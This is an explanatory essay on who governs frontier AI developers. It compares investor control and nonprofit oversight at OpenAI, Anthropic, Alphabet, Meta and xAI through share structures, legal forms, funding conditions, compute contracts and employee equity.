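# Investors or Independent Boards: Who Should Govern the Development of Advanced AI

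## What do investor control and nonprofit oversight mean in an AI company?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The work costs more than donors can give, so the money comes from investors or a rich parent company. Several also say they serve a public purpose. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes mission statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all invoke the good of humanity.

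An AI company's financial interests can conflict with its mission, and people disagree about who should decide when that happens. Under investor control, investors set the company's direction through votes, conditions on their funding or threats to leave. Nonprofit oversight gives a body that has no claim on the profits and is bound to a public mission the power to appoint directors or overrule the business.

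A developer might finish a new model and find evidence, but not proof, in its own tests that the model could help an amateur attack a hospital's computer network. Waiting six months for better safeguards would cost revenue and might let a competitor get ahead. The governance question is who can order the developer to wait.

The chief executive usually makes the first decision about a release. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace the board. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who says that the board normally decides whether to remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on the power to replace the board. Someone who appoints directors may therefore be able to influence a release only through the board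 and then the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of the company's directors. It has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and must work through the directors it elects.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can directly halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee's members come from the board of the charity that controls the company.

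### Whom the directors serve

All these people decide on someone else's behalf. Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, or for a charity's purpose. Loyalty means a director may not use the seat for private gain. Care means directors inform themselves before they vote; for the doubtful model, they would read the test results and question the people who ran the tests. Neither requirement determines whether to release the model. Courts in the United States seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so two careful boards could look at the same tests and choose differently.

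Companies differ in whom or what their directors have a duty to serve. In an ordinary business, directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the directors of OpenAI's charity owe their duties to the charity, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

A director's duty depends on which board they are serving on, so someone who sits on two boards can owe different duties on each. Most directors of OpenAI's charity also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. The memorandum requires yearly training for them on what they owe in each role. The training makes sense because a director could hear the case for delaying a model twice, once as the guardian of a charity and once as the director of a business with shareholders.

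### Votes and profits

Owning a company normally brings control rights, which are the power to appoint directors and make decisions, and economic rights, which are the claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Lawyers can separate the two almost at will, though most people think of them as one thing because an ordinary share carries both.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 shares, each with an equal claim on the profits. An investor owns 900 of them, all without votes, and employees own the other 100. A trust holds one extra share that earns nothing but lets the trustees appoint every director. If the company distributes $100 million in a year, the investor receives $90 million but has no say in who the directors are. If the directors then hold back a dangerous model and this reduces profit by $10 million, the investor bears $9 million of the loss. The trustees lose nothing, which may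 be a strength or a weakness of the arrangement.

An investor can own a large share of an AI company without controlling it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with the same economic rights as those on offer to the public, but with no votes except where the law requires them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group when the company completed its restructuring in October 2025. The OpenAI nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation at that time, held 26% but appoints the entire board.

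Large investors have fought such arrangements for decades. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, adopted the principle of one share, one vote as its first policy in 1985. Its *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) restates that principle in a letter to SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI. The Council argues that a board that answers to all shareholders in proportion to their stakes has to justify itself to the people whose money it spends. If a company insists on unequal votes, the Council asks that they lapse within seven years of the listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. The letter concerns Elon Musk, but the principle also applies to a trust that appoints directors and owns no shares.

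The Council also believes that unequal votes damage a company's value over the longer term. But in figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that unequal votes help, because founders of promising companies are in the best position to demand them and the figures cover only three years. Still, investors keep buying shares in such companies. Of all companies that listed in 2025, 41% had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

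### Three legal forms

The legal form of a company supplies the starting rules on duty and control, and three forms matter here.

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who work for the shareholders' benefit. The directors may still delay a dangerous model, because an accident could ruin the company and they can consider long-term profit. But they need to be able to justify the delay as serving shareholders, and a board that openly sacrificed shareholders' interests to protect outsiders would find its decision hard to defend. Lévesque notes that Alphabet is a corporation of this kind. Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity is a statement of intent and doesn't by itself change the duties of Alphabet's directors.

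A charity has no shareholders. It can earn a surplus, pay salaries and even own a business, but no one may receive its profits. Its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and a state attorney general supervises them. In return, it receives privileges such as tax exemption. A charity's board must decide whether releasing or delaying a model better serves the mission, and lost revenue matters only if it leaves the charity less able to pursue that mission. The need for money can still weigh heavily in the decision. Frazier (2025) recounts in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2019 that a nonprofit living on donations could not pay for frontier models, so they created a profit-making arm to support the mission.

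The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It is a for-profit company with no limit on the profits its shareholders may receive. Delaware law, which Frazier quotes, requires its directors to balance three interests: the shareholders' financial return, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The law does not weight or rank these interests, so directors have wide discretion. A board could defend delaying the model to protect hospitals as a balance of the three, and quite possibly could defend releasing it on the same grounds.

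Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the company's restructuring plans, saw this as a step down. He told Frazier in May 2025 that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit, and that the default form of the new company would not. Anthropic's founders chose the PBC form for themselves and had a related worry. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone besides the shareholders, or give them an incentive to do the weighing. A director who may protect the public, and whom only investors can re-elect, has permission without much encouragement. (Who can sue when a board gets the balance wrong is a separate matter, and the answer is narrower than one might expect.)

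A company can change many of the defaults. OpenAI Group is a PBC, but under the California Attorney General's memorandum its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and, according to NDTV Profit, warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value. One can therefore predict rather little about what a company will do with a dangerous model from its status as a public benefit corporation, without also reading its charter and checking who appoints the people who apply it.

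### Formal power and practical power

The charter covers only formal power, meaning votes, appointments, and rights to approve or forbid. Practical power comes from being able to withhold something the company cannot do without. Three such things matter most to an AI developer.

People without formal control of an AI company can still influence it, most obviously through money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures that Lévesque takes from its stock-market filing. A company that spends more than it earns has to go back to investors, who can refuse or set terms. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but they supply the computers on which it trains and runs its models, so they can get the board's attention without a vote. Employees also have influence because they can leave and take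 their knowledge to a competitor. The OpenAI nonprofit's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days of his dismissal.

Practical power can also become formal power. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that Musk argued in 2025 that he needed more voting control at Tesla, his car company, to feel comfortable building up its AI. He told investors that he wanted enough votes to steer the company, but that shareholders should still be able to remove him if he went crazy. Tesla's shareholders later approved a pay package that could give him a much larger stake. He didn't have the votes to compel them, but they evidently thought they needed him.

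Formal terms can limit what investors' money buys. Lévesque concludes from AI developers' need for capital that they all resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their legal form. If that were true without exception, there would be little reason to study formal power. But Lichtenberg explains that Anthropic's founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which issuing new stock cannot dilute. An investor who put in another $50 billion would therefore gain no control by voting and would have to bargain for it.

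### How five developers divide control

The entries below give the formal position at the five companies in December 2026. The entry for Anthropic gives the terms of its stock-market listing, from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The entry for xAI covers SpaceX, which acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, by a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that only the nonprofit can appoint OpenAI's directors, though others can also remove them.

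| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who holds the votes | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group) under the control of a charity | The OpenAI nonprofit appoints all of them | The nonprofit alone on appointments, with 26% of the equity in October 2025; its right of removal is not exclusive | OpenAI; California Attorney General; Not For Private Gain |
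| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The LTBT elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest | The seven founders, with 50.1% on general matters, including the remaining directors | Anthropic |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation, in Delaware when it listed | Shareholders | Founders to an outsized degree, through supervoting shares that predate the listing | Mint; Lévesque |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, in Delaware when it listed | Shareholders | Holders of supervoting shares that predate the 2012 listing, among them Mark Zuckerberg; votes grew more concentrated as early investors sold | Wang and Binnie; Mint |
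| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Holders of Class B shares elect a majority; all shareholders together elect the rest | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX's 2026 share offering | SpaceX; Council of Institutional Investors |

The Council of Institutional Investors also puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 88.4%, although it acknowledges in a footnote to the same letter that the filing contains no post-offering figure. The lower figure is safer to use, and Musk would control the company with either share.

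None of the five companies is governed purely by investors or purely by a nonprofit. OpenAI is closest to nonprofit oversight, since a charity appoints its whole board. But the charity's equity gives it a large claim on the profits, so it gains financially when the business does. OpenAI presents this as a way of aligning incentives, though it also departs from the idea of an overseer with nothing to gain. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but they share power with founders who do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, will own 3.2% of the ordinary Class A stock after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

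Outside investors control fewer AI companies than the phrase "investor control" suggests. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the outsized votes belong to founders, who are investors of a sort but not really the outside suppliers of capital that the phrase brings to mind. Nasdaq treats control by a founder and control by a trust alike, classing both SpaceX and Anthropic as "controlled companies", which are exempt from some of its usual requirements for independent directors. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. *Who controls powerful AI?*, from KSL, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and governance.

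Outside shareholders still have some ways to resist. Mint notes that shareholders of Google and Facebook could sue in Delaware or sell their shares. At SpaceX, a Texas rule blocks suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and an arbitration clause keeps investors from joining class actions. A small SpaceX shareholder who thought the company should withhold a dangerous model, or release a profitable one, could do little except sell.

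## Why did AI developers turn to investors, and how do investors gain influence?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014, and OpenAI's founders did not want one company to control the technology. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya) reports that the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI, at its founding, wanted to overtake Google, which it considered the leader. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

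As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so it depended on gifts. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI has put the total from all donors at about $130 million. Musk gave $38 million of that in the early years.

Donations were too small mainly because of the cost of computing. A developer trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and larger training runs were giving better results. OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 account of its dispute with Musk that its leaders had realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed about the amount, telling them by email in December 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Even at $1 billion a year, everything the donors gave would have lasted less than seven weeks.

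OpenAI's leaders considered many ways to raise money, including a cryptocurrency. When Musk later sued, OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed. Musk told the court that he "gave them free funding to create a startup". The jury found that he had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whose account of the early promises is right.

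Donations were too small only if OpenAI had to build frontier models itself. Frazier quotes Brockman as saying in 2019 that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, and that OpenAI did not aim to be the one to build it. A charity with $130 million could have paid for years of safety research or tested other companies' models. OpenAI had rejected that course in its 2018 charter because it believed that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough and that it had to work at the cutting edge to have any influence. That meant keeping up with Google's spending. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* cites a Wired report that OpenAI turned to profit to compete with corporate laboratories such as DeepMind.

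### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that its nonprofit controlled. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could profit only up to a fixed multiple. The promise of a return would help it raise capital and let it offer employees something like startup shares.

Each OpenAI investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance and accepted an operating agreement under which the company's mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

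The partnership first paid its own costs, such as salaries and computing. Any profits it then distributed went to investors and employees until they reached their caps, and the nonprofit received the excess. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* compares this to a waterfall, in which an investor's place in the payment order matters more than the nominal size of the stake. Later deals changed that order. Semafor reported in January 2023 that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and would hold a 49% stake after that.

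Under the 100-fold cap, an investor who put in $1 billion could keep at most $100 billion. If the stake earned $150 billion, the remaining $50 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it earned $90 billion, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake. When OpenAI announced the plan, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would not reach the cap until it had returned $1 billion.

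Below the cap, an investor gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does. The cap therefore did little to reduce the pressure for profit unless the company was extraordinarily successful. It determined who would receive the wealth if AGI produced it on a scale no company had seen before.

The rules also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests, including whether to pay investors.

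OpenAI could also renegotiate the cap when it needed more money. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would exceed 200-fold within four years. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that the multiples would fall.

### How much the developers have raised

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The 100-fold cap on returns did not automatically apply to Microsoft because it was not part of the first round, which according to Fortune (2019) included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict with the founding aims, because OpenAI did not have to license any particular technology and would refuse any licence that went against its mission. Microsoft's total investment had passed $13 billion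 by late 2025, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

Other investors joined on a much larger scale. In October 2024 a group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. In March 2025 OpenAI agreed to raise $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with $30 billion to come from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Banker's *OpenAI набра 40 млрд. долара в нов кръг на финансиране* (2025) describes this round as almost three times the previous record for private funding of a technology company.

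OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced another $110 billion in investment in February, from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. The round was more than 900 times what donors had given the charity.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, but they needed the same kind of money as OpenAI. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its stock-market listing and a private sale of shares in November brought in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

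The company has promised to spend even more than this on computing. News outlets give different totals based on its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mint counts more than $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity, or more than $750 billion when deals to lease chips are included. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes agreements whose final cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the highest figure for fixed commitments, $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, about half of which is due by the end of 2030.

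Half of $900.9 billion over a little more than four years is roughly $110 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The company could close that gap within a year if it kept growing as it has, but it would be in trouble if growth slowed much sooner than expected. Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that a developer that misjudged its growth by one year could go bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

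### Conditions on funding

Investors can gain influence over such a company without a board seat, most directly by attaching a condition to their money. The New York Times reported, from documents it had reviewed, that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt unless it became a for-profit company within two years. Lenders, unlike shareholders, have a right to get their money back even if a business does badly. OpenAI was losing money and needed cash for computing, so a debt of that size would have hurt it and might have discouraged future investors.

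SoftBank set a similar condition in 2025. It could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Potential investors also saw OpenAI's profit cap as a barrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI switching to a for-profit company to raise more cash*.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, a year before the first deadline, and removed the cap. It is hard to say how much the conditions influenced this, because its leaders had their own reasons. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the company's explanation that a cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Still, OpenAI stood to lose $10 billion from one investor, which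 gave it a strong reason to accept that argument.

Investors secured less change in who controls the company. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have given the nonprofit shares in a new public benefit corporation. The plan faced opposition from critics and in court, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The investors went ahead anyway. They evidently cared a great deal about the limit on their returns and were willing to let the nonprofit appoint the board.

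Investors can also set conditions that push a company towards a particular event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (headline figures in Singapore dollars) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised OpenAI in 2026 depends on OpenAI either listing on a stock market or reaching AGI. OpenAI has nevertheless put off its listing until 2027, so it can resist this incentive, at least for a time. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion if the company meets performance targets. If those targets concern sales or the use of computing capacity, delaying a model for a long time for safety reasons could cost Anthropic part of the money.

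### Control of computing supply

A developer with money still needs chips, electricity and data centres, which it must book years ahead. Several companies that supply these also invest in developers. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that year, and that much of the investment was credit for Microsoft's cloud computing service. An investor that pays this way can influence the company until it has paid in full.

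Exclusive contracts add to this dependence. Microsoft remains the only cloud provider for the interface other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their products, according to Verdict. Amazon has become the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

Anthropic's position is more complicated because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing, sell its models and compete with it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Google has invested about $23 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. Anthropic also owes Microsoft $44.9 billion. It must pay all three companies whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

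Anthropic also relies on these three companies to reach customers. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48% of its revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. If one of them disagreed with a decision by Anthropic's board, it might offer worse terms on the next contract or promote a competing model.

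But the suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Amazon and Google would each risk losing more than $100 billion of orders if they drove it away, and Anthropic buys from several companies, so a threat from any one of them is less serious. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk controls, gives it less protection. The agreement is worth $120.5 billion through 2029, but Mint reports that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore withdraw a large amount of computing from a competitor within three months, although he would give up the income.

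Fixed payments affect a board's choices even if no supplier makes a threat. In the earlier example of a developer that might hold back a model for six months, the developer would lose revenue while its computing bills continued. For Anthropic, six months of payments at the average rate through 2030 would be about $55 billion. The bills would probably be lower in the early years, and delaying one model would not stop sales of the others. Even so, each long-term contract makes it more expensive for the board to choose caution later.

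Lenders also have a growing interest in those payments. In some deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October 2026. At the end of June, Anthropic also owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon can therefore claim repayment if Anthropic does badly, or become a larger owner if it does well.

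### Employees' shares

Many employees are also investors, with a large part of their wealth in their company's shares. Paying staff in shares cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they normally wait for the company to arrange a sale to outside investors at an agreed price. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. If a board does something that frightens the buyers, they can lower their price or withdraw, and employees then get less money or none from the sale. One such sale was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

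This gives outside investors indirect influence. They don't have to persuade the board themselves if hundreds of skilled employees have the same financial interest and can threaten to leave. Money isn't employees' only motive, since some join for the mission and some have left over safety. But a researcher who would like the company to slow down may also have several million dollars that depend on it not slowing down.

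After a company lists on the stock market, employees can see every day how a board decision has affected the value of their shares. Once the restrictions on early sales end, they can also sell without waiting for the company to find a buyer.

### The need for another round

A developer that spends more than it earns has to consider what future investors will want, as well as what current ones have demanded. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $10 billion. It had hoped to raise $30 billion or more that autumn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After AI share prices fell, it raised a first installment of about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine cites CNBC as putting the round at $15 billion. The $11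 billion would cover roughly one more quarter of losses at the same rate.

Investors may not have to make demands, because managers already know that revenue growth will help them raise money. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 2026, though Altman had once called advertising a "last resort". The decision is consistent with pressure from investors, but advertising income could also make the company less dependent on them. Public evidence doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

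The influence investors gain from a company's next funding round depends on how badly the company needs the money and how many investors are competing to take part. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and sold its shares in November at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. It could easily have replaced any single investor who tried to dictate terms that month. When the market falls, investors tend to become cautious at the same time, and a company with large losses has fewer of them to turn to.

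### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind did not need new investors after Google bought it, because Google paid for its research. Its founders still worried about who would control the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years for an independent legal structure, such as one used by nonprofit groups. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

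Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. The Journal relied on people familiar with the negotiations, so Google's reasons are less certain than the outcome. But DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position. It made a pre-tax loss of £477 million in 2019, and in the same year Google's group waived about £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. An independent DeepMind would have needed either continued support from a company that no longer controlled it or another source of money on the same scale.

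Google owned DeepMind outright, so it could refuse without having to outvote anyone or attach a condition to a loan. DeepMind's researchers had some influence because they could have left, but the computers and the rights to their work would have stayed with the company.

Timing also mattered. OpenAI's leaders wrote the nonprofit's control into the partnership before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft had to accept it as a term of the deal. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after selling the company to Google, when Google no longer had to agree in order to acquire it. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind.

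## What is the case for letting investors steer?

DeepMind's founders did not want one corporation to control powerful AI, but Google's money kept their laboratory at the frontier. To defend that bargain, people who favour investor control need only show that investors protecting their own money make better decisions about AI than a charity's well-meaning directors would, even if the directors care more about humanity.

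### Staying at the frontier

A developer that falls behind has to study the most dangerous models from outside, and its competitors have little reason to copy it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument to investors. The company believes it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, although more powerful AI is also more likely to behave unexpectedly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a commitment to keep pace, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build the next ones, and it won't slow down alone.

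At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer suggested that OpenAI could have paid for this with donations, since Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman answered that he could not have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. At Stanford's rate, a charity would take about 67 years to raise $200 billion. Donations of $3 billion a year might have been enough in 2018, when Musk thought the work needed billions annually, but they would cover less than 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing in an average year through 2030.

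Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing but that the company's mission did not necessarily need them, according to Piedmont Exedra. One reply is that other companies will build the technology anyway. Griffin (2025) observes in *Who should control AI?* that safe AI from OpenAI won't matter if everyone else builds unsafe AI. If so, a careful developer protects the public only if it changes what its competitors do, and being at the frontier doesn't guarantee that.

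The need for money also doesn't justify giving investors control. Anthropic's public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, yet its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to WGCU. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. Any discount was small enough that Anthropic still raised a record sum.

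Investors may be less accommodating when a company is young or markets are falling. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told the Associated Press that AI was a risky investment in OpenAI's early years and is now "traditional investment in something we know works" (AM 870 The Answer, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, 2026). Even so, OpenAI kept important powers when it needed Microsoft most. Altman testified that Microsoft can sell only what OpenAI decides to commercialise, so if OpenAI withholds a technology for safety reasons, Microsoft doesn't get it. Developers have to offer investors a return, but they can often avoid giving them the final decision.

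### What the for-profit arm earned for OpenAI's charity

OpenAI called two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, to answer Musk's expert on nonprofits, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer.

Hemel examined the 100 largest charities in the United States and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. He said a subsidiary can be larger than its parent, as with the family trust that runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania and owns the $30 billion Hershey chocolate company. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its business.

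Coates testified that the nonprofit had benefited from creating the for-profit arm. "So you took $60 million, and you grew it into $200 billion," he said, according to KTVU. OpenAI has put total donations higher, at about $130 million, but that would still mean growth of more than 1,500-fold. The $200 billion roughly matches the nonprofit's 26% stake in a company valued at $852 billion, which is worth about $222 billion. Coates accepted that the nonprofit would own more of the company if it had never taken outside investment, but he called that "a much larger share of a much smaller pie", as quoted in techyes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). To be equally rich without investors, the nonprofit would have had to build a company worth $200 billion from donations.

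Schizer objected to the terms. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft asked whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more if the board had done its job. At a valuation of $852 billion, each extra percentage point of the company would have been worth about $8.5 billion to the nonprofit. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) that the nonprofit's 26% stake needs explaining because some earlier charities kept far more when they converted.

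Coates responded that Schizer had offered some of his opinions without quantitative analysis. The jury didn't have to choose between them, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Coates is probably right that investors made the charity far richer than donors could have. But the charity's mission concerns how AI turns out, which the $200 billion value of its assets doesn't measure. Selling chocolate pays for the Hershey trust's school without endangering the pupils, whereas OpenAI's business could harm the people its charity exists to benefit. Both professors were also defending an arrangement in which the charity controlled the business. Their testimony supports raising money from investors but gives little reason to let investors decide when to release a model.

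### Who watches the managers

An investor who loses money when managers make mistakes has a reason to watch them. The Council of Institutional Investors argues on this basis that boards should have to justify themselves to the people whose money they spend. A charity's directors lose none of their own money if the company they oversee wastes $1 billion, and they may not find out unless the managers tell them. Tasha McCauley, who served on the OpenAI nonprofit's board from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. She and her colleagues came to doubt what the chief executive told them.

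Large investors can insist on information before they pay. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that Microsoft investigated OpenAI's capabilities and that he visited OpenAI's offices. Microsoft's teams also looked for any agreement that would prevent OpenAI from taking the investment. These are sensible checks for a buyer, but Microsoft could have done them thoroughly without learning whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.

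Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the directors of joint-stock companies, the ancestors of today's listed companies, don't watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Most shareholders in a listed company have little reason to check anything. Someone with $10,000 invested in a company worth $1.5 trillion would do all the work of studying its safety tests and receive almost none of the benefit. Amazon and Google have much more at stake in Anthropic, but they also sell it computing, so they may prefer that it train and release more models.

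Griffin thinks that investors will put growth first and that a nonprofit board may endanger the business, so she would give control to employees. Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company, listed in 2021 with a special class of shares for its staff. If each of those shares carries ten votes, employees need only a little over 9% of the stock to outvote everyone else. At the delivery company UPS, employees own about 15% of the shares and have 64% of the votes. An AI developer's employees would understand its products better than a pension fund does, but they would also have a financial interest in its decisions. Joshua Achiam, who works on safe deployment as OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million.

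### Measuring success

Profit also gives investors a way to judge managers. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that managers told to pursue several goals have no principled way to choose between them, and that nobody can hold them to account. A public benefit corporation seems to have this problem, because the law tells its board to balance three interests without ranking them. Anthropic mentions its "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus and warns that it may not achieve that purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. It would be hard for a shareholder to prove from the company's accounts that it had failed to benefit humanity.

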